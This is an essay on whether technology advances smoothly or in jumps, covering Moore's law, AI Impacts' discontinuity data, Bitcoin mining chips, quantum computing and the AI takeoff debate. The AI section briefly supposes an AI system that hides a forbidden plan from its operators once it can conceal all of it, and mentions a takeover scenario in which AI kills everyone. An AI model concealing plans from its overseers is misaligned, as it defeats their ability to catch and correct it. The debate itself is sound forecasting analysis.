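growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth by the number of transistors on a chip, which rose by a steady 35% a year on a logarithmic scale, doubling about every two years. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing leading semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. This "effective" number rose more than 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year. Since growth did not speed up, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor.

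Guzey and colleagues object that this result depends on what counts as an idea. The same exponential curve is consistent with either a fall or a rise in productivity. Productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971.

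For transistors, the percentage definition is easier to defend. Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, argued at a conference described in *Is Science Slowing Down?* that a material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension lets about 5% more of them fit on a chip, however many it held before. For crops, the choice is less clear. An essay published by the OECD notes that American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, so percentage growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Research productivity therefore stayed constant if measured by bushels added, or fell by a third if measured by percentage growth.

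Another reply is that the figures are correct but unsurprising. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* asks why anyone would expect the 26th doubling to be as easy as the first, when 25 doublings have made chips about 32 million times as dense. *Is Science Slowing Down?* argues more generally that steady progress from exponentially growing effort should be the default expectation. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, the American economy would be growing by about 50% a year. In a simple model where total progress rises with the logarithm of total effort, exponentially growing effort produces linear progress.

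The count of researchers is also uncertain. Bloom and colleagues found an eightfold increase instead of an 18-fold one when they tried to exclude companies' research on things other than semiconductors. Guzey and colleagues assume that half the remaining research had nothing to do with transistor density, that the average researcher became a quarter as productive because talent moved elsewhere, and that ageing companies halved everyone's output. Under these assumptions, ideas became twice as easy to find.

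The last three adjustments are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues reply that measuring researchers by their wages already allows for differences in talent. They also doubt that the number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 as in 2005. A large increase in effort still looks likely, even though the exact factor of 18 looks uncertain. Even an eightfold increase over 43 years is growth of 5% a year.

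Newer work challenges the claim that ideas have become harder to find across the economy. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms produce more patents per unit of research input than before, but that firm growth has declined after accounting for patents. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) finds sharply rising returns to research in American census data on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, and suggests that new ideas now make competitors' technologies obsolete faster. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* blames markets that have become worse at turning inventions into productivity. These findings matter for economic growth and arguments about AI that rely on research productivity, but they do not show that the effort behind Moore's law stayed constant.

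Rising effort explains the steady rate better than it explains the absence of jumps. Suppose research productivity falls by a fixed percentage each time the transistor count doubles, at the rate implied by the 18-fold estimate. If the research workforce had stayed at its 1971 size, the transistor count would have grown about 1,200-fold by 2014, when it actually grew more than a millionfold. Annual growth would have slowed from 35% to 9% on a logarithmic scale. The curve would still have had no jump, but a forecast from the early trend would have been far too high.

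Progress may require growing effort even if existing ideas lead to new ones. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* derives exponential progress from inventors combining existing ideas. It assumes that inventors try to combine every existing idea in each period, so the number of attempts has to grow with the stock of ideas. As partial support, it cites the roughly exponential growth of research spending.

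In computing, sales funded much of the improvement. Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which better chips attract buyers, whose spending funds the next improvement. Sales of personal computers grew by 9% a year between 2000 and 2010, and Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in about a decade. If chips improve more slowly, customers have less reason to replace them, and manufacturers have less money to develop the next generation, which can slow improvement further.

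### One change, several benefits

Smaller transistors were faster, used less power and cost less per computation. For decades, chip makers improved all three by shrinking transistors, without needing a separate invention for each.

Shrinking also turns one steady trend into several. If performance depends on a power of a component's length, each 30% reduction in length improves performance by the same factor. That factor is about 1.4 if performance varies inversely with length, 2 if it varies inversely with area, and 2.9 if it varies inversely with volume. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* uses such differences to help explain why some fields improve faster than others.

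Chips suit this approach because they contain huge numbers of nearly identical parts. Cars do not, and nobody knows how to make one that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, which would be about six doublings beyond the most efficient cars.

When a single change improves several measures, their smooth curves are not independent evidence that technology in general progresses smoothly. Component counts, speed and energy use followed similar paths largely because all three depended on transistor size. Disks are more informative because, as Farmer and Lafond note, their performance depends on different physics. But computers need both processors and storage, so demand for the two is still linked.

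Making components smaller can also improve some aspects of performance but not others. After Dennard scaling ended, smaller transistors no longer brought higher clock speeds. In disks, smaller magnetic grains allowed more data per square inch but held it less reliably. Components can therefore keep shrinking at the same rate while progress slows on the measures that users care about.

### Smoothness from the data

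Some of the smoothness comes from how people collect and choose the data. Sparse records can hide a period of stagnation, and yearly or industry-wide averages can spread a jump over several points. A broad field looks smoother than a narrow one, just as the average progress of 25 projects fluctuates less than the progress of one.

The choice of measure may matter more. Acquisition Talk's *Is science slowing down* (2018) argues that important advances come from revolutions in thinking and suggests that progress looks like a straight line partly because of hindsight. People plot computations per second because they already know that computers became important and that this measure kept improving.

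Choosing among even a few measures can make progress look smooth. Suppose a technology has five plausible measures, and each independently has an even chance of containing a jump. There is a 97% chance that at least one is smooth, so someone who picks a measure after seeing the data can nearly always find a smooth curve. Real measures are usually related, which lowers this figure, but the choice can still matter. The first transatlantic telegraph cable brought an enormous jump in the speed of a short message but no jump in bandwidth.

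Selecting series for their smoothness cannot fully explain the three hardware records, because engineers and buyers cared about transistor counts, disk density and cable capacity before anyone knew how those curves would continue. Selection is a bigger problem for series that switch devices or measures halfway, and for claims that technology in general has been smooth.

### Beyond large hardware industries

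Small improvements should multiply into smooth progress in any technology with many parts and many people working on them. This effect smooths progress much less in a young field with only a few projects, where a single success can change the record. Successive S-curves can also occur in other technologies, but only if alternatives exist and somebody will buy them before they are the best.

Chip makers also had advantages that helped keep progress smooth and that few industries share. They could improve several properties by shrinking one kind of part, dozens of companies coordinated around the same next step, and customers kept paying for many generations of chips. In the early twentieth century, according to Thompson and Spanuth, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive many household appliances. In principle, its sales could have financed better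 motors and attracted more buyers, as happened with processors. But performance per dollar improved too slowly, and manufacturers ended up building specialized motors into each appliance.

The other subjects that Bloom and colleagues studied suggest that exponential growth is less common than linear growth. Guzey and colleagues found that, of transistor counts, crop yields, life expectancy and the productivity of the American economy, only transistor counts grew exponentially. Growth in the other three was closer to linear, though American life expectancy rose by an average of 0.38 years per year from 1900 to 1949 but only 0.18 from 1950 to 2010.

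## Where jumps occur

Computing speed probably jumped in the 1940s. Otherwise, the main records for processors, disks and cables show changes in the rate of progress rather than large discontinuities. Other technologies have jumped much further, and how they did so suggests where computing could still jump.

### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and particle accelerators, and found 88 discontinuities that each equalled at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 equalled at least a century of progress, and 14 of those were also robust. Ten events produced all 14, because one event can break several records at once. When it was completed, for instance, the Pyramid of Djoser was both the tallest structure ever built and the tallest still standing.

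Two of the ten events were the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866. The table lists the other eight.

| Event | Date | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, a British steamship | 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
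| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| R-7, the first intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

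Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, such discontinuities made up 1.4% of a trend's new data points but accounted for 14% of its total progress.

These percentages are loose upper bounds, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions from readers, questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, then chose the cases that looked promising and had usable data. The researchers may have missed some jumps, since they often studied only part of a trend's history. The trends also overlap. Four of the ten events broke records in just three trends, the speeds at which passengers, messages and weapons could cross the Atlantic.

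The count also depends heavily on one person's judgement. Grace decided which discontinuities were robust and rejected 25 of the 39 large ones. Two obscure eighteenth-century cotton gins, for example, seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but the data are so poor that they may omit other machines. Grace would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three of the ten events. The *Great Eastern* might be one of those removed, because its 400-year jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years if ship sizes were growing hyperbolically.

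The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* avoids some of the selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Its author found big discontinuities in 12 of them (24%) and guessed that a third of those would pass the stricter test, which gives 8%. But he mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia entry and his own judgement. He counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips, as a big discontinuity, although he noted that the first ones were worse than existing transistors. Nordhaus's figures show no jump in computing per dollar when the MOSFET appeared in 1959.

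It is therefore fairly common for a technology to have a large jump at some point in its history, but rare in any particular decade. Both sources estimate the chance at roughly 0.1% a year, or about 1% a decade, for a given technology or trend.

### Which measures jump

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measure. A product feature is a desirable property of a usable object, such as the size of a ship, that covers only a small part of the object's purpose. A technical feature is a physical quantity, such as the intensity of a light source. Product performance is closer to the object's whole purpose. An example is the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day.

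| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large discontinuities per trend | Trends with at least one discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Product performance | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 33% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13% |

Product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 measures. Features may be easier to measure, but builders can also improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired 25 miles into the air when the previous known record was about one mile. Its shells carried little explosive, its barrel wore out quickly and it was too inaccurate to aim at anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but hadn't been worth building.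 The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years.

Computer buyers can make similar trades. The first flash drives were decades ahead of disks in access speed but stored far less per dollar. A government can also buy a record-breaking supercomputer by spending more than anyone has before. Price-performance is harder to raise this way because it measures performance relative to cost. None of the three cost-adjusted measures in the study had a discontinuity, though Grace warns that the data for these measures were especially poor.

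The shape of the earlier trend also matters. All ten trends that looked linear at some times and exponential at others had discontinuities, compared with about half of the 20 that consistently followed one shape. Moore's law and related trends are among the consistent ones, so it is about what one would expect that they had few jumps.

Jumps also tend to accompany changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one sharp rate change, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a discontinuity. At least 14 of the 20 trends with discontinuities had a sharp rate change, compared with at most one of the 18 without. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link probably comes from the method, which can record the start of faster growth as a jump. Still, progress may not return to its old rate after a jump. The rate can also change without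 a jump, as it did several times for disk density.

### The aeroplane's hidden progress

For about eighty years before 1919, passenger liners held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic and gradually became faster. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If the aeroplane could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet, and the shortest crossing was about 1,600 miles.

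Aeroplanes became faster while engineers extended their range, but this progress did not affect the Atlantic speed record until a plane could fly the whole way. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the best liner, which added sixteen years of progress in aircraft speed to the record at once. AI Impacts lists the jump as 351 years of progress at the previous rate, while Korzekwa puts it at about 500.

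A short calculation shows what makes such a jump large. Suppose the logarithm of the record grows by *a* a year and that of a challenger by *b*, which is larger. The challenger draws level with the record but has to wait another *T* years to qualify, because it falls short on something else, such as range. When it qualifies, it is ahead by a factor of e^((*b* − *a*)*T*), so the discontinuity in years is

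*D* = *T* × (*b* − *a*) / *a*.

If the challenger qualifies from the start, *T* is zero and the record starts to grow faster but doesn't jump. If the old record hardly improves, *a* is small and even a short wait produces a large discontinuity. For example, if the challenger doubles every eight months and the record every 50 years, a wait of less than two months produces a 10-year discontinuity. If the record instead doubles every two years, as transistor counts did, the same discontinuity requires a five-year wait.

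Computing has thresholds of this kind, but most of them only partly exclude new technologies. For example, AI developers adopted 16-bit arithmetic gradually over several years. A new memory that is too small or expensive for laptops may still sell for use in cameras or satellites. Crossing an ocean offers no such niche, because an aeroplane that can fly only half the distance is useless for it.

### Missiles and a jump one could have predicted

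In 1945 the fastest aeroplane that could carry a military payload across the Atlantic flew at 288 knots. The Soviet R-7 missile of 1957 reached about 10,000 knots and cut the Moscow to New York flight time from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

A slower missile could not have made the crossing. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it needs a certain speed to cover a given distance. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees has a horizontal speed of

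√(*g* × *R* / 2),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *R* the range. For a range of 1,600 miles this is about 6,900 knots, 24 times the speed of the 1945 aeroplane. Unless aeroplanes had become vastly faster in the meantime, the first missile to cross the Atlantic was bound to cause a large discontinuity.

As Grace points out, a forecaster could have predicted this jump. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, and their speed implied their range. The Atlantic record alone gave no warning, but someone who plotted rockets separately could have estimated when they would reach intercontinental range and how fast they would then be.

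Tracking new technologies as well as the established one would also help forecasters of computing hardware. A forecaster who had plotted the falling losses of hollow-core fibre alongside those of solid glass could have estimated when the two curves would cross. This only works if somebody publishes results for the new technology while it still performs worse than the established one.

### New physics

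The strength of explosives doubled twice over roughly a thousand years, from about half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT for the same weight, which added another 11 doublings at once. Chemical explosives release energy from the bonds between atoms, whereas nuclear weapons release the far greater energy inside atomic nuclei, so chemists could not have reached that level by gradually improving TNT.

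According to Grace, three other circumstances may have added to the jump. The United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project. By the time scientists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge effort to build one. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so there was no small, weak version to start with. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives of the same power.

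Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature known jumped in the late 1980s and then kept rising faster than before. The first superconductor, mercury, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, and the record rose slowly from 1911. Physicists thought a 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached roughly this limit, and a year later a related material passed 90 kelvin. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before.

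Most new physics doesn't cause a jump. Grace estimates that scientists made about 70 discoveries of similar importance in the twentieth century, yet only a few jumps resulted. Particle accelerators, which depend directly on physics, showed no discontinuity of more than ten years. In computing, giant magnetoresistance made disk density grow faster but didn't make it jump, and the first commercial optical fibres barely outperformed coaxial cable. Both technologies could start with versions that worked only slightly better than existing products. The vacuum tube, the likely cause of the 1940s jump in computing speed, is an exception.

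### Bitcoin and chips built for one task

A neglected measure can also improve abruptly when people start paying for it. Before the digital currency Bitcoin began in 2009, few people had a reason to want enormous numbers of SHA-256 hashes. SHA-256 is a fixed procedure that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Computers called miners compete to add new transactions to Bitcoin's ledger, and the winner receives new bitcoins. They can only guess, repeatedly changing one number in the data, hashing the result twice and checking whether the final hash is below a target.

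*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) describes how miners moved through four kinds of chip. An ordinary processor (CPU) has circuits for many kinds of program, and most of those circuits waste energy when the chip repeats one calculation. Software released in 2010 moved the work to graphics chips, which can test many guesses in parallel. In 2011 miners began using field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a user can rearrange. Miners could lay out every stage of the hash as a production line that finished one guess per clock cycle. The first application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) arrived in January 2013. They had this layout built in permanently and could do nothing else.

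*The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020) lists the most energy-efficient mining hardware at each date. The table gives two kinds of surplus calculated from these figures. The fourth column compares each machine with the trend of the machines before it, as AI Impacts would. The last column shows how far the hardware's energy efficiency had moved ahead of a doubling every two years since 2007.

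| Hardware | Date | Joules per trillion hashes | Surplus over the series' own trend | Total lead over a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARM Cortex A9 (CPU) | October 2007 | 877,193 | None | None |
| ATI 5870M (graphics chip) | September 2009 | 264,550 | No earlier trend | 1.5 years |
| X6500 (FPGA) | August 2011 | 43,000 | 1.1 years | 4.8 years |
| Avalon (ASIC) | January 2013 | 9,351 | 0.6 years | 7.9 years |
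| KnCMiner Jupiter (ASIC) | October 2013 | 1,484 | 1.4 years | 12.4 years |
| ASICMiner BE300 (ASIC) | September 2014 | 187 | 0.3 years | 17.4 years |
| Antminer S19 Pro (ASIC) | March 2020 | 30 | None | 17.2 years |

No single machine came close to a 10-year discontinuity, even against the slower baseline, but between 2007 and 2014 mining hardware moved more than 17 years ahead of ordinary chip progress. Because intermediate machines spread out the gain, this was a period of rapid growth, though it would look like a moderate discontinuity if only the 2007 CPU and the 2014 ASIC were compared.

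The size of the jump also depends on the starting point. The ARM chip is a low-power design for phones, and miners mostly began with less efficient desktop processors. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) puts the improvement since 2009 at nearly 10,000-fold. At one doubling every two years, that equals about 27 years of progress in less than five.

The comparison between an early ASIC and a graphics card comes closest to showing a jump. Taylor reports that the ASIC was 40 times as energy-efficient as a leading card, equal to 10.6 years of progress if efficiency doubles every two years. A little of that progress would have been expected in the time since the card's launch, and FPGAs were already up to five times as efficient as graphics cards. The ASIC was only about eight times as efficient as the best FPGAs, which is equal to six years of progress, minus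 the time between the two devices.

The same ASIC was only 4.4 times cheaper than the card for a given speed, but prices varied by seller and month. Avalon sold its first 300 machines for $1,299 each, which made them about 34 times cheaper than the card for the same speed. Less than two months after delivering the first one, Avalon was charging $5,500, which cut the advantage to about eightfold. A scarce machine that makes money can sell for much more than it costs to build, so the seller keeps part of the jump in price-performance.

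ASIC designers could improve their chips quickly at first because they could adopt manufacturing methods that already existed. Their first chips had features nominally 130 nanometres wide, when graphics chips were already at 28. By mid-2015, two and a half years later, they had reached 16 nanometres. If area shrinks with the square of that width, this is a 66-fold reduction, which would take about 12 years under Moore's law. After that, they had to wait for new manufacturing methods, as other chip designers did. From September 2014 to March 2020, energy efficiency doubled only every 2.1 years.

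Better design could not sustain the faster pace. SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, notes that designs for miners changed little after a few one-time optimizations, because the calculation never changes. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) argue more generally in *The accelerator wall* that the returns to specialized chips will diminish as transistor counts stagnate. Specialization mostly gives a one-time boost to performance, after which progress depends on transistors again.

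Money determined when the jump in Bitcoin mining happened. The price of a bitcoin rose from $0.08 in July 2010 to $1,242 in November 2013. The chip maker Butterfly Labs needed about $500,000 for the masks that print its circuits, and it took more than $250,000 in orders on the first day. Between early 2013 and early 2015, the network's total hash rate doubled every 38 days, compared with every 261 days before. By the end of that period, it was about 12 years ahead of the earlier trend, because miners were buying more machines as well as better ones.

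The same could happen with other tasks. *Arch2030* (2016), a report on the future of computer architecture, says specialized hardware can be up to 10,000 times as energy-efficient as software on a general-purpose chip. A gain that large would be a clear discontinuity for a task if it came in one step. It is most likely for a calculation that is simple, unchanging and valuable enough to justify the cost of a specialized chip. It would barely change general measures of computing, because a chip built for one calculation, such as Bitcoin mining, cannot run ordinary software.

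### Quantum computers

Quantum computers combine new physics with strict thresholds. Their basic units, qubits, can be in combinations of 0 and 1. An exact description of *n* qubits can require 2^*n* numbers. At 16 bytes per number, describing 50 qubits takes about 18 petabytes of ordinary memory, and each further qubit doubles that. If engineers add ten reliable qubits a year, the memory needed to simulate the machine this way grows 1,024-fold every year. On suitable problems, a quantum computer could therefore go from useless to far ahead of ordinary machines within a few years of steady progress.

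In October 2025, Google reported that its Willow chip took about two hours to measure how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system. Google estimated that a leading supercomputer would need about three years, 13,000 times as long. Top supercomputers would take about 15 years to become 13,000 times faster at the 87% yearly growth in speed that Nordhaus reported.

That figure depends on the best method known for ordinary computers, which can improve suddenly. In March 2025 D-Wave claimed that its quantum computer had simulated magnetic materials in minutes, a task it said would take a supercomputer nearly a million years. Other researchers soon simulated some of the same cases on ordinary machines. Both tasks also suit quantum hardware unusually well, so neither result implies a jump in computing generally.

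Breaking encryption would be a more consequential jump. Ordinary computers raised the record for factoring hard numbers from 512 bits in 1999 to 829 bits in 2020, or about 15 bits a year. At that rate, they would reach the 2,048-bit numbers used in a common form of encryption around 2100. A quantum computer that factored one sooner would be ahead of the trend by the number of years remaining. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that this would take fewer than a million imperfect qubits, down from 20 million in a 2019 estimate but still far more than any machine then had. The reduction came from better algorithms and error correction, which a chart of qubit counts would not show.

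### When a task becomes affordable

A use of computing can appear abruptly even if hardware improves smoothly. Suppose 100 online shops pay clerks 1.2 cents to check each photograph customers upload. A program could do the job equally well, but the computing initially costs 32 cents per photograph, and that cost halves every two years. The fourth column shows what would happen if the value of checking a photograph instead varied between shops, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 32 cents.

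| Year | Computing cost per photograph | Shops using the program, same value | Shops using the program, spread values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 cents | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 cents | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 8 cents | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 4 cents | 0 | 60 |
| 8 | 2 cents | 0 | 80 |
| 10 | 1 cent | 100 | 100 |

The cost falls below 1.2 cents after about nine and a half years. If all the shops pay the same for clerks, they switch almost together, and the number of photographs checked by computer jumps from zero to its maximum. If clerk costs vary widely between shops, computer use grows steadily, even with the same fall in computing cost. Real buyers also need time to notice the lower cost and change their systems, which makes adoption more gradual.

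A forecaster who knows the cost trend and the clerks' pay can predict the date of the switch. An error of a factor of two in the starting cost or the clerks' pay shifts the date by two years, and an error of a factor of ten shifts it by almost seven. The computing required for a task that no computer has done before may be uncertain by far more than a factor of ten.

Deadlines can also turn steady gains in computing speed into jumps in usefulness. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes 32 hours to compute, but two doublings of speed cut that to eight hours, which is soon enough to be useful.

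Bitcoin miners crossed such a threshold in the opposite direction. Taylor's figures imply that, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a graphics card used about $1.45 of electricity a day for each billion hashes per second, and an early ASIC less than 4 cents. As new machines joined the network, miners earned less for the same amount of hashing. Once a billion hashes per second earned less than $1.45 a day, owners had reason to switch off graphics cards that worked as well as ever.

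### Conditions for a jump

The evidence for these conditions comes mostly from case studies, so they are rough guides and no one has tested them as a set. A jump is more likely when:

- the record has been improving slowly, so that even a modest advance equals many years of progress;
- a faster-improving technology cannot compete until it reaches a minimum range, size, accuracy or price;
- the first version that works at all must already be very powerful, as with a missile or a chain reaction;
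- the measure covers one feature, and builders can improve it at the expense of cost or usefulness;
- money suddenly reaches a measure that few people had tried to improve, especially if they can use tools that other industries have already developed;
- the task is narrow and fixed enough to build into a chip;
- many users would adopt the technology at about the same price.

A jump is less likely when:

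- performance already doubles every year or two;
- many competitors have long earned money by improving the same measure;
- the measure counts cost as well as performance;
- a new technology can find buyers while it is still worse than the old one;
- performance depends on many parts that engineers have to improve separately;
- the measure averages over many tasks or products.

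## What the curves imply about AI progress

AI meets some of the conditions for smooth progress and some of the conditions for a jump. Many companies compete to improve the same systems, and those systems depend on many parts. But an AI system may be useless for a job until it reaches a certain accuracy, and many employers might then adopt it at about the same price. Smooth hardware curves can show that AI progress will be smooth only if hardware is a fair comparison for AI, smooth progress on a measure has smooth consequences, and the process behind past progress keeps working the same way.

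Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano (2021), who study the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about all three assumptions in a debate about takeoff, the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far beyond them. Christiano expects world economic output to double within four years before it first doubles within one. He calls this a slow takeoff, although a four-year doubling is growth of 19% a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or 2.8% a year. Yudkowsky expects no such economic warning. In his main scenario, the economy grows at its usual rate until an AI system kills everyone.

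### Hardware as a comparison for AI

In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano gave two reasons to expect smooth progress in large industries. Valuable technologies usually take a lot of work, and the more valuable a technology is, the more people work on it. Those people find the easy improvements early, so no later improvement adds much on its own. He thinks this holds for machine learning as well as semiconductors.

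Yudkowsky and Christiano interpret the history of computer Go differently. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky counts this as a break in the trend, because AlphaGo added few new ideas to existing AI technology but played far better than earlier programs. Christiano estimates that the jump equalled a few years of progress and attributes it to a change in who was working on the problem. A single programmer had written most of Zen, an earlier Go program, whereas DeepMind had a large team. Once several large teams compete, none can gain that advantage again. In a further discussion of AlphaGo with Yudkowsky and Cotra, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

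Carl Shulman sided with Christiano in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He argued that game ratings and scores on standard AI tests do not rise by ten years' worth of progress in one year, and that measures used by larger markets are smoother still. He accepted that nuclear weapons were an extreme jump, but said the big gains in military power per dollar came later, with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade.

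Grace found no substantial discontinuity in either of the two AI trends that AI Impacts examined. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out on the chart. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier results, though that trend was very short. Grace acknowledges that two trends are too few to show that AI progress is typically smooth. Christiano's argument also depends on trends jumping less when more people try to improve them, and she leaves open whether they do.

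Yudkowsky objects that people who argue for smooth progress implicitly use competitive manufacturing industries as the comparison and treat each abrupt case as an exception. Moore's law is open to this objection, since it became famous partly because it lasted. AI Impacts' sample has the opposite bias, because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. Neither was chosen at random or for its resemblance to AI.

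AI has probably become more like the semiconductor industry since 2021, when Christiano estimated annual spending at about $10 billion on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research. By 2026 data centres were buying enough memory to cause a worldwide shortage. This strengthens the comparison for the systems that large companies are already building, but not by much for an approach that only a few people are pursuing, where one success can still change the record.

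Hardware also affects AI directly, since better chips make AI systems cheaper to train and run. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr, who worked on one of the main measures of AI progress, makes the strong assumption that computing ultimately limits all progress in algorithms. If that is even partly right, the steady trends in AI depend on continued exponential growth in computing. But the computing that AI companies use depends on their budgets as well as on chip prices, so a smooth price curve doesn't guarantee smooth growth in computing. AI chips have recently given about 49% more performance per dollar each year, and a company that quadrupled its budget in a year would gain far more computing from the extra money than from the better chips.

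### Whether base rates apply

Rob Bensinger, who took part in the discussion with Christiano and Ngo, doubted that the history of other technologies provides much evidence about AI. He imagined someone in 1800 who learns that new physics will one day allow a bomb to destroy a city. To estimate how much more destructive such a bomb could be, that person should think about the physics, because the history of boats and buildings contains almost no information about it. Bensinger argued that the effect of the first AI with human-like general intelligence likewise depends on how intelligence works, and that human intelligence has already transformed the world.

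Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people need a starting estimate before they know the details. If one technology in 20 has made a sudden jump in something people care about, someone who knows nothing else should give the next technology a 5% chance of doing so, and change the estimate as they learn more. "Entirely new physics" would be a reason to raise it a lot. Shah saw no equivalent reason for AI, because he did not think general intelligence was a different kind of thing from what neural networks already do.

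Critics disputed the 5% as well. In the comments on the *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, the author of the 50-technology sample cited his figure of 24% for big discontinuities. Shah found 24% reasonable for a field's whole history but gave four reasons for a much lower figure here:

- The jump would have to come at a particular point, around human-level ability.
- Researchers have worked on AI for 60 years and have already found many of the easy improvements.
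- Nobody can name a specific feature of AI that should cause a jump.
- The jump under discussion is much larger than most of those in the sample.

The first reason alone makes a large difference. If a field's history lasts a century and a jump is equally likely at any time, a 24% chance of a jump over the century means about a 2.7% chance in any one decade. The third reason is weaker, since people in 1900 could not have named nuclear fission either.

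Holden Karnofsky, who also took part, raised a practical problem for Bensinger. New companies constantly claim that they will revolutionize an industry, and many of their claims are plausible given the physics or engineering. Someone who gives AI more than a 5% chance of an enormous jump because nothing rules it out would have to believe many of those companies too, and most of them would disappoint. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought the historical cases could be informative even if AI works differently from bridges and steam engines, because the same kind of people develop all of them. The cases show how rarely people make great leaps of insight, and how often they overestimate the difference between a new technology and an old one.

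Base rates are therefore a reasonable starting point, but we can conclude little from them. Bensinger and Yudkowsky think that general intelligence is a known special case, while Shah and Christiano think it is more of what AI developers already have. Hardware curves provide no evidence about which view is right.

### Smooth measures and abrupt consequences

Even if AI technology improves steadily, its effects might not. Yudkowsky distinguishes between the technology, the thinking it makes possible and the effect of that thinking on the world. He sees no reason why a machine with 95% of the necessary ideas should have even 10% of the effect of a machine with all of them. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans, but they have not built spaceships. Similarly, nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of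 its transactions.

Some of his thresholds come from the surroundings rather than the technology. An AI system that could hide 95% of a forbidden plan would have reason not to act, because its operators would catch it. A slightly better system that could hide the whole plan might act. Regulation can also limit how much an improvement matters. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, so designing it in an hour would barely speed up its release as long as trials and approval take much longer.

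Steady improvement can make an AI system suddenly useful. Suppose a job has multiple steps, a mistake in any step ruins the result, and the system's error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 20-step job | Success on a 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 88% | 53% |
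| 5 | 0.31% | 94% | 73% |

The error rate falls along a smooth exponential, yet success on the longer job rises from about one attempt in 40,000 to nearly three in four. Someone watching only the longer job would see almost no change for a year, then rapid improvement. But that improvement still takes about three years, and observers could anticipate it from results on the shorter job. For an employer who needs a success rate of at least 50%, however, the system goes from useless to acceptable during year 4.

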